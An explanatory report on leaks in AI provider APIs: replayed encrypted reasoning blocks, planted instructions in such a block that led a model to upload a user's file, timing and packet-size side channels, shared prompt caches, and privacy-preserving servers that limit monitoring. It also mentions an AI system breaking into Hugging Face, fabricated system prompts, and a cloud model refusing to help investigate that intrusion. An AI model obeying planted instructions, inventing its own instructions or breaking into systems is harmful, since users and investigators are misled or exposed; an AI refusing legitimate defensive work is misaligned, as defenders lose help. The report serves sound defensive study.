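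Earlier studies measured the student immediately after distillation and so missed this recovery. A company trying to build a leading model is very likely to keep training the student after distillation. The same objection applies to summaries of reasoning, whose effect also disappeared after further training.

The agencies' proposal is somewhat stronger than the method in this experiment because it would alter answers only for suspects, so a provider could damage those answers severely without affecting anyone else. But the provider would have to identify the distillers first, and any honest customer it suspected by mistake would get bad answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that the companies check the quality of the answers they collect, partly to detect such countermeasures.

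These experiments used small models and only maths problems, so the exact results may not hold for a large model that learns to write software. The underlying difficulty will probably remain, because a researcher who asks for a proof needs all the steps, and a distiller can learn from the same steps.

*Just Security* argues that technical defences can't solve the problem as long as distillers gain a lot and risk almost nothing. It recommends export restrictions first, then sanctions if the companies continue. Bessent has threatened both, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

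## What leaks when the client holds hidden data for the server?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' reasoning traces from customers but still send them the traces in encrypted form. The customer's software stores the encrypted text and returns it with the next request. In 2026 researchers recovered hidden reasoning without breaking the encryption, because the providers' servers accepted encrypted text in conversations other than the one that produced it.

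### Why providers hide reasoning but still send it

Providers hide reasoning to hinder distillation and because it can contain material the model would leave out of its answer. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, explain that developers train models to keep harmful information out of answers but are wary of training the reasoning the same way. Training the reasoning might teach a model to disguise it, which would make the trace less useful for monitoring.

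The model often needs its reasoning again, though. In the clean-up job described earlier, the result of a deletion may come back seconds or hours later, and the model then does better if it can read its previous reasoning as well as its commands. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* reports a gain of about 3% from this on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs.

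Either the server or the client can store the reasoning between requests. With a stateful API, the server keeps the conversation, and the client sends only an identifier and the new message. With a stateless API, the server keeps nothing, so the client resends the whole conversation, including the encrypted reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* recommends the stateful mode and tells developers who use the stateless one to return every encrypted thought exactly as they received it.

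With the stateless design, the provider doesn't have to store conversations, and customers can choose zero data retention. For customers who do, OpenAI always treats storage as switched off. Its server decrypts the returned reasoning in memory, uses it for the next answer and discards it without writing it to disk.

The customer's copy can last much longer. Claude Code records each session on the user's disk. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking there for the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted string with no text. Even if the provider keeps no copy, copies may therefore remain on laptops, in backups and in public code repositories.

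### The sealed block

No provider had published the details of its encryption by July 2026, so outsiders inferred the structure from the blocks and from which changes caused errors. The blocks appear to use a standard method called authenticated encryption with associated data, which has four parts:

- The ciphertext is the reasoning in scrambled form, and only someone with the provider's key can unscramble it.
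- The nonce is a number that the provider uses once, so that the same reasoning encrypts differently each time.
- The authentication tag is a short code that the provider calculates from the rest of the block with its key. If anyone changes the block, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects it.
- The associated data is information that the tag protects but the encryption does not hide, such as the model's name.

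Customers must be unable to read a block, alter it or use it anywhere else. Encryption prevents reading and the tag prevents alteration, but neither prevents reuse elsewhere, because an exact copy of a genuine block also has a genuine tag. To stop such reuse, the server has to record which user, conversation and model a block belongs to, and compare that record with the request in which the block comes back. The associated data is a natural place for this record, but in mid-2026 the providers' blocks did not contain enough of this information.

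### Green's report and the August study

The cryptographer Matthew Green noticed the gap in May 2026, after an agent he was setting up returned an error about a signature in Claude's reasoning. His Cryptography Engineering post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, reports that encrypted reasoning blocks from one OpenAI or Anthropic account worked in another. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number in one session, and the number came up in a new session on a different account, where nobody had mentioned it. Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers' reasoning.

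Green could do little by replaying blocks across sessions. When he told the model to keep some data secret, it mostly did, even when he replayed the block in a new session. OpenAI called his report unreproducible, and his scripts reached the company too late. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays but said it might add a warning for developers. Green thought Anthropic's response was reasonable, given how little he had shown. He still advised both companies to make blocks unusable across sessions and accounts before anyone found a harmful use.

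Panfilov and colleagues tested the interfaces of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July and found that blocks of hidden data from all three worked in other sessions and for other users. Most blocks also worked with other models from the same company. The Gemini models they tested all accepted one another's blocks. The GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from older OpenAI models, while the older models accepted only their own. Among the Claude models, only Fable 5 produced blocks that the others could not use.

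The team used this flaw to recover the hidden reasoning as readable text. They checked the result on 120 programming problems per model by comparing its length with the number of reasoning tokens each provider had billed. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three companies, with 82 to 89% of traces within 5% of their original length. The team had no original text to compare, so they could not confirm that the words matched.

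The recovered text also showed that the summaries customers receive can mislead them. For one maths problem, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working towards a solution step by step, but in the recovered reasoning the model began by recognising the problem and stating its answer.

The team told the providers, Microsoft, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing. All the providers acknowledged the report, and by August the team could no longer reproduce its results. But the distillers that OpenAI caught in late July were already using the flaw to move encrypted reasoning between conversations.

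### What the public logs contained

The team collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face, and recovered reasoning from 315,320 blocks in them. A language model searched the recovered text for private information and found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. About 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one such block.

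The figure of 367 overstates the harm to real people, because much of the personal information came from benchmark sessions in which an agent handled an invented person's details. In real users' sessions, the team counted 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys, along with 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses.

Attempts to clean up a session repeatedly caused leaks. When a user asks an agent to remove secrets before publication, the model may list the secrets to remove in its hidden reasoning. The user then publishes a log that looks clean but still contains the list, inside an encrypted block that the user cannot read or edit.

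Real users' sessions contained 704 private items, 640 of which also appeared in the visible conversation. This is better evidence of accuracy than the matching lengths, because invented text would be unlikely to contain the same names and keys. The other 64 are less certain. The team suggests that they came from the model's memory of the user or that the user had deleted them from the visible text, but some could also be recovery mistakes.

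The search was not a full audit, and the results apply only to the interfaces as they were in early July. Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones. This seems likely, since people mostly publish logs they believe are harmless.

They also demonstrated two other risks, though only with a few examples. First, the hidden reasoning can contain harmful information when the visible answer is safe, so a classifier that reads only answers would miss it. Second, someone could share a session with instructions planted in an encrypted block. In one test, the model treated such instructions as its own earlier reasoning and wrote a script that also uploaded the user's presentation to an outside server. A careful user could have spotted the upload in the script, but nothing in the readable conversation explained it.

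### Two ways to prevent reuse

A provider can keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the client only a random identifier. A leaked log then contains no reasoning to recover. The server should still check that the identifier belongs to the account that sends it. But the provider has to pay for storage and run a more complicated service, and it cannot offer this design to customers who want zero data retention.

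Customers also lose some freedom to move their conversations. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the company would not release encrypted reasoning for stored conversations. The developer therefore could not move a conversation to another project or resume it after 30 days. Stored conversations can still branch, as Schmid notes for Google's interface in *Gemini Interactions API Quick Start*.

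The alternative is to keep sending encrypted blocks but bind each one to its origin. Binding a block to an account is simple because the server can compare the account recorded in the block with the one already identified in the request, without storing anything.

Binding a block to a conversation is harder, because developers have good reasons to change conversations. They shorten old turns to save space, try different continuations and switch to cheaper models partway through. Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain in which each block carries a fingerprint of what came before it:

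fingerprint = H(user, conversation, H(previous reasoning, salt₂), salt₁)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes. The salts are extra values mixed into the calculation. If someone copies a single block into a new conversation, its fingerprint does not match and the server rejects it. Someone who replays a whole conversation in order can still pass this check, but they need much more than one leaked block. To let developers remove old turns, the team suggests checking only that the remaining blocks are in order.

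Binding does not protect blocks that people have already published. To protect those, the provider would have to retire the old key, which would also stop customers from continuing old conversations. The team therefore recommends a transition period, during which customers could prove they own a conversation and have its blocks reissued.

| | Reasoning stored on the server | Encrypted blocks bound to their origin |
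|---|---|---|
| What the client holds | A random identifier | The encrypted reasoning |
| Zero data retention | Not possible | Possible |
| Main cost to the provider | Storage and a more complex service | Checks on every returned block, and support for old conversations |
| Main cost to developers | Conversations are harder to move or resume later | Editing earlier turns or switching models can lose the reasoning |

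In both designs, the model has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, so a customer may still be able to get the model to reveal that reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" and recommend also training models to refuse such requests. A provider could avoid the problem by deleting the reasoning after every turn, but the model then couldn't use it in later turns.

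### What the providers adopted

Anthropic chose to bind each block of reasoning to what came before it. Its developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, explains that for newer models the server checks everything before a block, including the instructions, the tools and every earlier message. If any of it has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has asked the server to drop the affected reasoning and continue.

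According to Anthropic's help page, also titled *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to everyone using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, it applies only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse from new accounts.

Some developers have to rewrite software that shortens old turns, inserts reminders or changes the available tools during a conversation. They can avoid the rewrite by dropping the reasoning, but this can make the model produce many more tokens, which they pay for. Legitimate model switches also lose the reasoning. When Fable refuses a request and another Claude model takes over, the second model cannot read Fable's reasoning. However, keeping earlier turns unchanged makes a conversation cheaper and faster to process, because the server can reuse more of its previous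 work.

Anthropic also binds blocks to accounts, but only for Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. This protects users whose logs leak, and it hinders distillers who move their collected conversations to a new account after a ban. For blocks from other models, including Opus 5.5, Anthropic says only that it may drop a block if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing. The August team's failure to repeat its attack suggests that other defences protect the older blocks, but these may not be enough to keep an old log private.

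OpenAI lets developers leave the reasoning on its servers or receive it in encrypted blocks. The server removes reasoning that comes back from a different organisation, a different family of models or a more capable model in the same family. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes reasoning if someone has edited the earlier conversation or if the label for the end user has changed.

OpenAI's rules are somewhat looser than Anthropic's. A developer can delete whole items from the history without triggering the check, which makes long conversations easier to shorten. Requests also pass the end-user check if the developer never labels its users, so a developer that runs all its customers' chats through one account gets little protection between customers unless it adds the labels.

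Google has said less about its fix. Its *Interactions API* stores conversations on the server by default, which keeps the reasoning away from the client, but developers can turn this off. The Gemini release notes list no change to encrypted reasoning between the August disclosure and mid-October. Panfilov and colleagues could no longer reproduce their results on Gemini either, so Google must have changed something without announcing it in those notes.

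### Instructions, tool definitions and client code

Users can't read encrypted reasoning on their machines, but clients often hold other material unencrypted. Codex's published code, for example, contains the model's instructions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code arranges each request with the system prompt first, then project details, then the conversation. Since this happens on the user's computer, a determined user can presumably read it all.

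Client code also reveals how the client communicates with the server. ReqLLM, an independent software library, supports a protocol that Codex uses but that is not part of OpenAI's public interface. The library's documentation describes how Codex sends its instructions and tool definitions, and cites OpenAI's published code as the authority. OpenAI released that code deliberately, so this was not a leak, but developers could work out the protocol of any client whose code they can read.

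A developer can keep its instructions off the user's machine by adding them on its own server, as the shop does with its returns policy. But the model still reads them and may reveal them in its answers. Green put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model never to disclose it. The model kept the secret out of its visible answers, but he worked it out from how long the model spent reasoning.

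A model can make up the hidden instructions it appears to leak. Green tried to extract the providers' own hidden instructions through their APIs and concluded that there were none. GPT and Claude both still responded that they had some, and generated plausible fakes when he pressed them. A published "system prompt" obtained by asking a model therefore needs checking against another source, such as the client's code.

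Passwords, access keys and other customers' data should never be in the client or the prompt, because users can read the client and may be able to extract anything in the prompt. If the shop's assistant needs to look up an order, the model can request the lookup and the shop's server can add the password when it carries out the request. The model never receives the password, so it can't repeat it in an answer or in its reasoning.

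Rules that work only while they are secret should also stay out of the prompt. If the prompt includes an instruction to offer unhappy customers up to 20% off, a shopper may discover the limit and ask for it. The shop's server should decide who qualifies for a discount and reject any offer outside the rules. Instructions about tone, the returns policy and descriptions of harmless tools can stay in the prompt, because the shop loses little if someone publishes them.

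The shop's server should also accept only ordinary text from shoppers. Green warns that users who can insert their own structured data into a conversation may be able to add reasoning blocks from elsewhere and change how the model behaves.

People should delete the encrypted blocks from agent logs before sharing them. If a secret has appeared in a conversation that is still in use, Anthropic advises developers to remove the secret and every reasoning block after it first appeared, because later reasoning may repeat it. Anyone who has already published a log with the encrypted blocks should replace the passwords and keys that the agent handled, since deleting the log won't remove other people's copies.

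## What do timing and message size give away?

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not its length or the moment it travels. AI services use the same encryption as other websites, called TLS, and McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation between the two lengths as

encrypted length = original length + a constant

A streamed answer crosses the network in many small packets. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can measure the size and timing of each packet without reading the text. The AI provider could disguise these patterns, but only by sending extra data or making users wait. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) therefore treats such leaks as by-products of efficiency rather than faults in the encryption.

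Customers can measure delays too, and may learn about the provider's model or other customers' prompts, whereas an eavesdropper learns about the user. The defences also differ, because disguising packet sizes does not stop a customer from timing an answer.

### Shared prompt caches

When a server processes a prompt, it can keep the intermediate results for a few minutes in a prompt cache. If another prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and the first token arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can learn from a fast first token that somebody else recently sent the same opening.

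*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024, using the team's own accounts. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. In half the measurements, one account sent a prompt, then a second account sent one with the same first 95%. In the other half, the second account sent a new prompt. The team compared 250 response times of each kind and counted a difference only if it had less than a 1 in 100 million chance of arising by luck.

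Of the eight providers that cached prompts, seven shared a cache between customers. OpenAI was one of them, though only for a model that turns text into numbers for search. The test also showed that this model processes text strictly from left to right, which OpenAI had not published.

A customer can learn only a limited amount this way. The customer has to guess a long opening exactly, and testing a guess puts it in the cache, so a second measurement can't show whether it was already there. Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts token by token. They thought the risk might be greater when the prompt is a known form and the customer lacks only the personal details.

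At least five providers made changes after the team warned them, and the usual fix is a separate cache for each customer. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also kept a separate cache for each workspace within a company's account on its own API. Anthropic says Bedrock and Google Cloud still separate caches only by organisation, but Google says on its page about Anthropic's models that each cloud project has its own cache.

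Giving each account its own cache does not protect people who share an account. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between customers who connected directly. When the same requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many providers under its own account, all three shared caches between OpenRouter's users. On Groq, every test prompt hit the other user's cache, while on OpenAI 4.8% did. Both providers' responses state how many tokens came from the cache, so detecting these hits did not require timing. Users who supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter had separate caches.

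### Hiding cache hits

Separate caches also repeat work when customers send the same text, such as a popular agent's instructions. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) proposes separating customers only from the point where their prompts diverge, and estimates from simulations that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit. The proposal relies on the shared part containing nothing private.

A provider can also share the whole cache and delay the first token until it would have arrived without the cache. *Mirage* (2026) adds this delay once someone has tried many continuations of the same opening. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) hides every hit on a cache entry that came from outside the request's own group, even if it came from the same account, because an agent, a reseller's customer or a thief with a stolen key may be using that account.

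At full load on two servers, their system handled 98% as many requests as a fully shared cache, while separate caches for each account managed 95%. When accounts had more text in common, separate caches fell to 80% and their system stayed at 98%. But it delayed cache hits by about a third of a second on average. Sun and Xiao (2026) prove in *Where the Savings Go* that some such loss is unavoidable, because any speed-up that customers can notice also leaks information, so if nothing leaks, only the provider benefits from sharing.

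A cache hit might also shorten the wait for other requests, and delaying the response to that one request wouldn't hide this. Sun and Xiao tested for this effect on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs by sending prompts of roughly 100,000 tokens alongside very short ones. They found no measurable effect on the short requests, so this timing leak seems hard to exploit on large services for now.

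### The lengths of streamed tokens

If a server sends each token in its own packet, an eavesdropper can subtract the fixed overhead from each packet's size to get the number of characters in the token. For example, DeepSeek's models split "severability" into "sever" and "ability", which would appear as lengths of 5 and 7. Many words have those lengths, but a long sequence of lengths fits far fewer plausible sentences. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier attack by Weiss and others reconstructed about 27% of answers from token lengths.

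McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, up to 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. Their classifiers used only packet sizes and timings. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it found with how many of its alarms were right. Scores were 82 to 84% for Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78% for Amazon's Nova models.

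The team then projected these results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. For 17 models, an eavesdropper would find a fifth of the targets with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because the published figures are consistent with a test of only about 2,300 unrelated questions. A single false alarm among them would have cut the projected share of correct alarms from 100% to less than 5%. The study shows convincingly that topics leak, but not that an internet provider could pick out one conversation in 10,000.

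McDonald and Bar Or compared three defences. Random padding, which adds filler of varying length to each packet, lowered the classifier's score on GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Batching five tokens into each packet lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, though batching protected most other models much more. Fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and doubled or tripled the traffic. They think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods, but better classifiers could change that.

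Cloudflare introduced random padding after the work by Weiss and others, and OpenAI and Microsoft later adopted it. By November 2025, Mistral and xAI had also deployed fixes. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

Padding protects only the connection that carries it. If the shop's server receives a padded answer from the provider and passes it to the shopper's browser one token at a time, someone on the shopper's Wi-Fi can see the original token lengths. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with ten possible medical topics. Its classifier identified the topic from 73% of GPT-4o's API streams, but from 92% of the streams of a chatbot built on GPT with a common web framework.

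Zhang and colleagues examined seven arrangements and found that only the chatbots run by companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had full protection, with batches padded to several thousand bytes. The researchers recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation, on average, from the less protected services. Their attack needs many sample conversations from the same application, so it is most realistic for a specialised chatbot with a limited range of questions.

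Packet patterns can also identify the model and the type of work. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, distinguished ten downloadable models with 97.7% accuracy and six kinds of prompt with 76.7%. They also identified the type of task that groups of agents were working on together, such as bug fixing or contract analysis, with up to 90.7% accuracy. The researchers ran the models on their own machines and their classifier chose from a fixed list, so accuracy would probably be lower on a public service.

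### Speculative decoding

Many services speed up generation with speculative decoding. A small model or some other shortcut guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. When the text is predictable, most guesses are right and the server sends several tokens together in a large packet; otherwise it may send only one. Packet sizes therefore reveal how predictable the answer is, even if the provider makes all tokens look equally long.

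Wei and colleagues recorded the packet patterns for 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to recognise them. When the answers had little randomness, the classifier identified the question 78 to 100% of the time across four versions of the technique, compared with 2% for guessing. The 78% came from a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user, where accuracy fell to 24% when the answers were more random.

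In those tests, the eavesdropper knew the exact questions. When the eavesdropper had only a separate list of common diseases, the classifier picked a disease with symptoms similar to those of the correct one 23 to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing.

One version of speculative decoding leaked the provider's data to customers because it drew its guesses from a store of earlier conversations. When several tokens arrived together, a user could infer that the store contained that phrase. Researchers extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours. Providers can prevent this leak by filling the store with public text only.

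Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to chance, but multiplied the text data by 230. Random padding of up to 48 bytes used roughly five to nine times the original data. It reduced accuracy to near chance for two of the versions, but accuracy for the third was still 27 to 34% when the eavesdropper knew the questions. Batching 20 steps still left accuracies of 9 to 52%, and users would see the answer arrive in chunks.

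### The length of hidden reasoning

The wait before a visible answer depends partly on how much the model reasons first, and Green used this delay to work out the secret in an application's instructions. His post on Cryptography Engineering describes 80 trials with an eight-bit secret, in which the model reasoned longer when a bit was 1 than when it was 0.

The size of the encrypted reasoning, the reported token count and the response time all showed the difference. A provider that kept the reasoning on its servers would still leak this difference through response time. Green chose tasks of very different lengths to make the effect clear.

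Better encryption can't stop timing and message size from leaking information. Green suggests that a model could check whether a request is allowed before reasoning about it, but that check often requires reasoning too. Keeping secrets out of the prompt is still the surest remedy.

### Do pixels leak less than text?

None of these studies measured a remote display, so the comparison has to rely on how the designs work. If a display sends only changes, its traffic rises and falls with activity on the screen. Ordinary video compression has a similar effect, because a still scene needs less data than a moving one. Researchers were identifying websites from encrypted traffic as early as 2002. A cloud browser moves the website's own traffic to the provider's data centre, but the traffic that carries the pictures to the user may still form a recognisable pattern.

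Traffic from the user probably reveals more with a remote display than with a chatbot. A chat app can send a whole message at once, but a remote display usually sends clicks and key presses as they happen, which exposes the user's typing rhythm. Sending the screen as pictures makes the lengths of individual words harder to infer. Without padding, a remote display therefore probably reveals less than a chatbot about the exact wording and more about what the user is doing.

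Constant-rate sending would hide both timing and message size, because the server sends packets of the same size at fixed intervals whether or not it has new output. For text, this takes less bandwidth than the factor of 230 suggests. Fifty packets a second of 1,024 bytes each come to about 0.4 Mbit/s, at most a twelfth of a modest video stream. For video, the provider would have to send at the peak rate all the time or let the picture get worse in busy scenes. A provider that wants to hide these patterns should therefore pad the text rather than switch to video.

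### What each defence costs

| Defence | What it hides | Main cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Exact packet sizes, but not timing | Several times more text data | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Batching | Lengths and timing of single tokens | Text arrives in lumps | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, probably for other reasons |
| Batching with padding to a large size | Most of the pattern within an answer | More data and less smooth text | Chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
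| Per-customer caches | Other customers' prompts | 5 to 20% less throughput in the *Isonomy* tests | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others |
| Holding back cache hits | Other requests' prompts, even within one account | Customers lose the faster start | Research systems |
| Constant-rate sending | Packet sizes and timing, if it continues through pauses | Constant traffic and some delay | No provider in these studies |

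Padding can also weaken the protection of the weights. If the machines that hold the weights add the padding, they need a higher egress limit to let it through, and an intruder could replace the padding with stolen data. Rerunning the model to check its answers would not catch this, because the padding isn't part of the answer. The provider can avoid the problem by adding the padding on a separate machine that forwards the text.

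## What do users give up when everything sits with the provider?

A provider that keeps the model, the filters and the logs on its own servers can protect them well, but its customers then have to trust it a great deal. It can read whatever they send, it alone decides what the model refuses, and it can withdraw the model. Outsiders have few ways to check that its safeguards work as described.

### Who can read the prompts

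TLS hides a prompt from eavesdroppers on the network, but the provider's server has to decrypt it before the model can use it. A lawyer who pastes in a client's contract has therefore shown it to the provider, and possibly to anyone who later breaks into the logs or gets a court order for them. The provider can promise not to read prompts, but it can change that policy, and an engineer repairing a fault may be able to read them regardless.

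Providers usually reply that they need some access to catch misuse. Apple and Google take a more ambitious approach for the AI features on their devices by using servers that their own staff can't see into.

iPhones and Macs run small models locally and send harder requests to larger models in the cloud. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* aims to give those requests the same privacy that users expect from the device.

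The device first uses attestation to check which software the server is running. Apple publishes the software for every production build, and Willison (2024) highlights its promise that devices will send data only to servers running publicly listed software. If Apple secretly installed a version that copied prompts, devices should refuse to send data to it, and if Apple listed that version, researchers could find the copying code.

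The device then encrypts the request for the approved servers. A server decrypts it, runs the model, returns the answer and keeps nothing, which Apple calls stateless computation. According to a passage quoted by Gruber (2024), staff can't log in and watch because Apple left out the tools for controlling a server remotely or inspecting a running program. Apple also requires "non-targetability", meaning an attacker shouldn't be able to single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system.

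The security firm Trail of Bits considered Apple's design far better than many existing ones. But Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that the promise to keep no data can hold only if the servers just run models. If Apple also trained models on the requests, it would retain some of the data.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where its most demanding requests run on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Researchers have forged attestations on such hardware, so Apple added protections. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, every machine in the Google fleet is listed in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on secrets in hardware from at least two independent vendors. An attacker who extracted Intel's key would presumably still need the other vendor's key. Apple controls all the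 software, so users still depend on Apple to write it properly.

Google's version, Private AI Compute, was announced in November 2025 and runs Gemini models on the company's own AI chips. Requests first pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address. An anonymous token shows that the user is entitled to the service without identifying them. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the device uses attestation and encryption to connect to the protected servers. When the work is spread over several machines, they also check one another's attestations and encrypt the data they exchange. Google says in its technical brief that administrators cannot get into the running programs.

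Google hired the security company NCC Group to review first the architecture and then selected components, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). The reviewers found a timing leak in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions, and three flaws in the attestation software. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that Google rated the timing leak low risk because traffic from many users makes it hard to match a request to a person.

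### Safety checks when the operator is blind

In both systems, the prompt is still readable inside the protected server, so a classifier running there can read the prompt and the answer, stop a harmful exchange, and report only a verdict to the provider. Refusals then work much as they do on an ordinary server.

Monitoring suffers more, because the provider's staff can't read the exchanges to check whether the classifier was right. If the verdict comes with an account name, the provider can still close an account that triggers many flags. If users connect with anonymous tokens, it learns only how often the classifier fires. In either case, it can't study the jailbreaks that got through, because they produce no flag and leave no text. It would have to learn about them from bounty programmes or its ordinary service.

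Users need to know what the classifier looks for, because a program that can report requests about weapons could also report requests about a political party. Publishing the software with the classifier included would let users check this, but attackers could then practise evading it on their own copy.

A check that runs on the device keeps the prompt even more private, but users can switch it off, and the provider learns nothing unless the device reports back.

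A provider can also read prompts in the normal way but keep no logs of them. It can still run every live check, including activation probes, and count flags for each account, but it can't review later what people asked. Privacy is also weaker than with protected hardware, because customers have to trust that the provider deletes everything.

| | Who can read the prompt | Live refusals | Later review of the text | Patterns across requests |
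|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in protected hardware that reports a verdict | The approved program | Yes | No | Counts of verdicts, if they carry an account name |
| Check on the device, with a server that staff can't see into | The device and the approved program | Only for users who leave the check on | No | No |
| Ordinary server with no retained logs | The provider, while it handles the request | Yes | No | Only what the provider tracks as requests arrive |

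Providers have become less willing to give up the ability to review use of their most capable models after the fact. Anthropic's 30-day rule normally requires someone to keep the logs, even if that is the customer, while OpenAI still offers zero data retention, backed by its automated review. A hospital that wants the strongest Claude model but no logs anywhere will probably have to settle for a weaker model.

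Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting customers verify for themselves that a protected server doesn't save, copy or log their data in a way that allows later access. If a server passed this test, the provider could not also review its logs in the ordinary way. In principle, the hardware could prove a weaker claim, such as that only an approved scanning program can read the log.

### Computing on encrypted prompts

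Homomorphic encryption would go further, because the server would never decrypt the prompt. As a toy example, suppose a user wants to add two private numbers, 3 and 5. The user multiplies each by a secret 7 and sends 21 and 35. The server adds them and returns 56, which the user divides by 7 to get 8. The server never receives the original numbers. Real schemes are much harder to break and can also multiply encrypted numbers, which a language model needs.

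This would prevent the provider from monitoring content. The server could run a classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the user could read it. The server could in principle still refuse requests by multiplying the encrypted answer by the encrypted result, so that a harmful answer came out as zeros, but the provider would never know that it had refused anything.

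This method is not yet practical. Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered it too slow for large models in 2025. Protected hardware, by contrast, can reduce speed by as little as a few per cent, which is probably why Apple and Google chose it.

### Who decides what the model refuses

Customers of a cloud model have no say in its rules, and the rules can change overnight. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, customers who had done nothing wrong lost it for almost three weeks. A model can also behave differently after an update that the customer didn't ask for.

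Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argues for letting customers run their own safeguards. Its main example is from July 2026, when AI that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model. The switch delayed its response. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch quickly because hosting such models is its business, but Talos thinks most companies would have been stuck.

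Talos calls this delay a "safety penalty" that affects defenders but not attackers, who can choose a downloadable model that rarely refuses or strip the refusals out of another. Talos wants to keep safeguards, but under the control of the organisation that uses the model.

The Hugging Face case shows that a badly timed refusal can do real harm, but Talos gives no figures for how often this happens. It advises security teams to start by measuring their own refusal rates.

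A team that wants more control can run a model on its own hardware, which removes outside refusals but requires specialists, a lot of money and sometimes months of waiting for chips. It can instead rent managed capacity for a model of its choice, but dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared servers may bring the provider's filters back. Talos also suggests that companies in one industry could jointly fund and govern a shared model. They would have to agree on the rules, and they would all need the model at once if the whole industry were attacked.

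The cheapest option is a gateway that sends most work to a cloud model and passes any refused prompt to a smaller model that the team controls. The team keeps the stronger model for ordinary work and always gets some answer in an emergency. But the team has to maintain two systems, and the two models may interpret the same prompt differently.

### The case for and against downloadable weights

All the fallback models Talos recommends are available only because someone published their weights. With a downloaded model, a company can keep its prompts in-house, and no provider can withdraw the model or change it without notice. Researchers can also test it as much as they like.

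The loss in ability is now fairly small. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public closed models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the field Talos cares about. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026) put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

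The practical gap may be even smaller for a defender without special approval, because Claude Fable 5.1's classifiers limit it to roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8. A fair comparison for that defender therefore uses the model that actually answers their requests.

Downloaded models are useful because nobody but the user can control them, and the case against them starts from the same fact. As with stolen weights, anyone who has a copy can remove its safeguards, and the provider can't recall the copy or force a fix on people who don't want one.

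Talos reports that after providers banned state-sponsored hackers, the hackers moved to models they hosted themselves. Talos takes this as a reason to free defenders from restrictions. The bans also ended the hackers' access to the closed models, and the downloadable ones gave them an alternative.

Releasing a model helps attackers little if it is no better than what they can already download, but a model that is well ahead gives them abilities they could otherwise get only through an account. The defenders' argument for release is therefore strong for models somewhat behind the leaders. For the most capable models, a provider can exempt vetted security teams from some filters, although a team that applies during an attack will probably get access too late.

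### Can outsiders check the safeguards?

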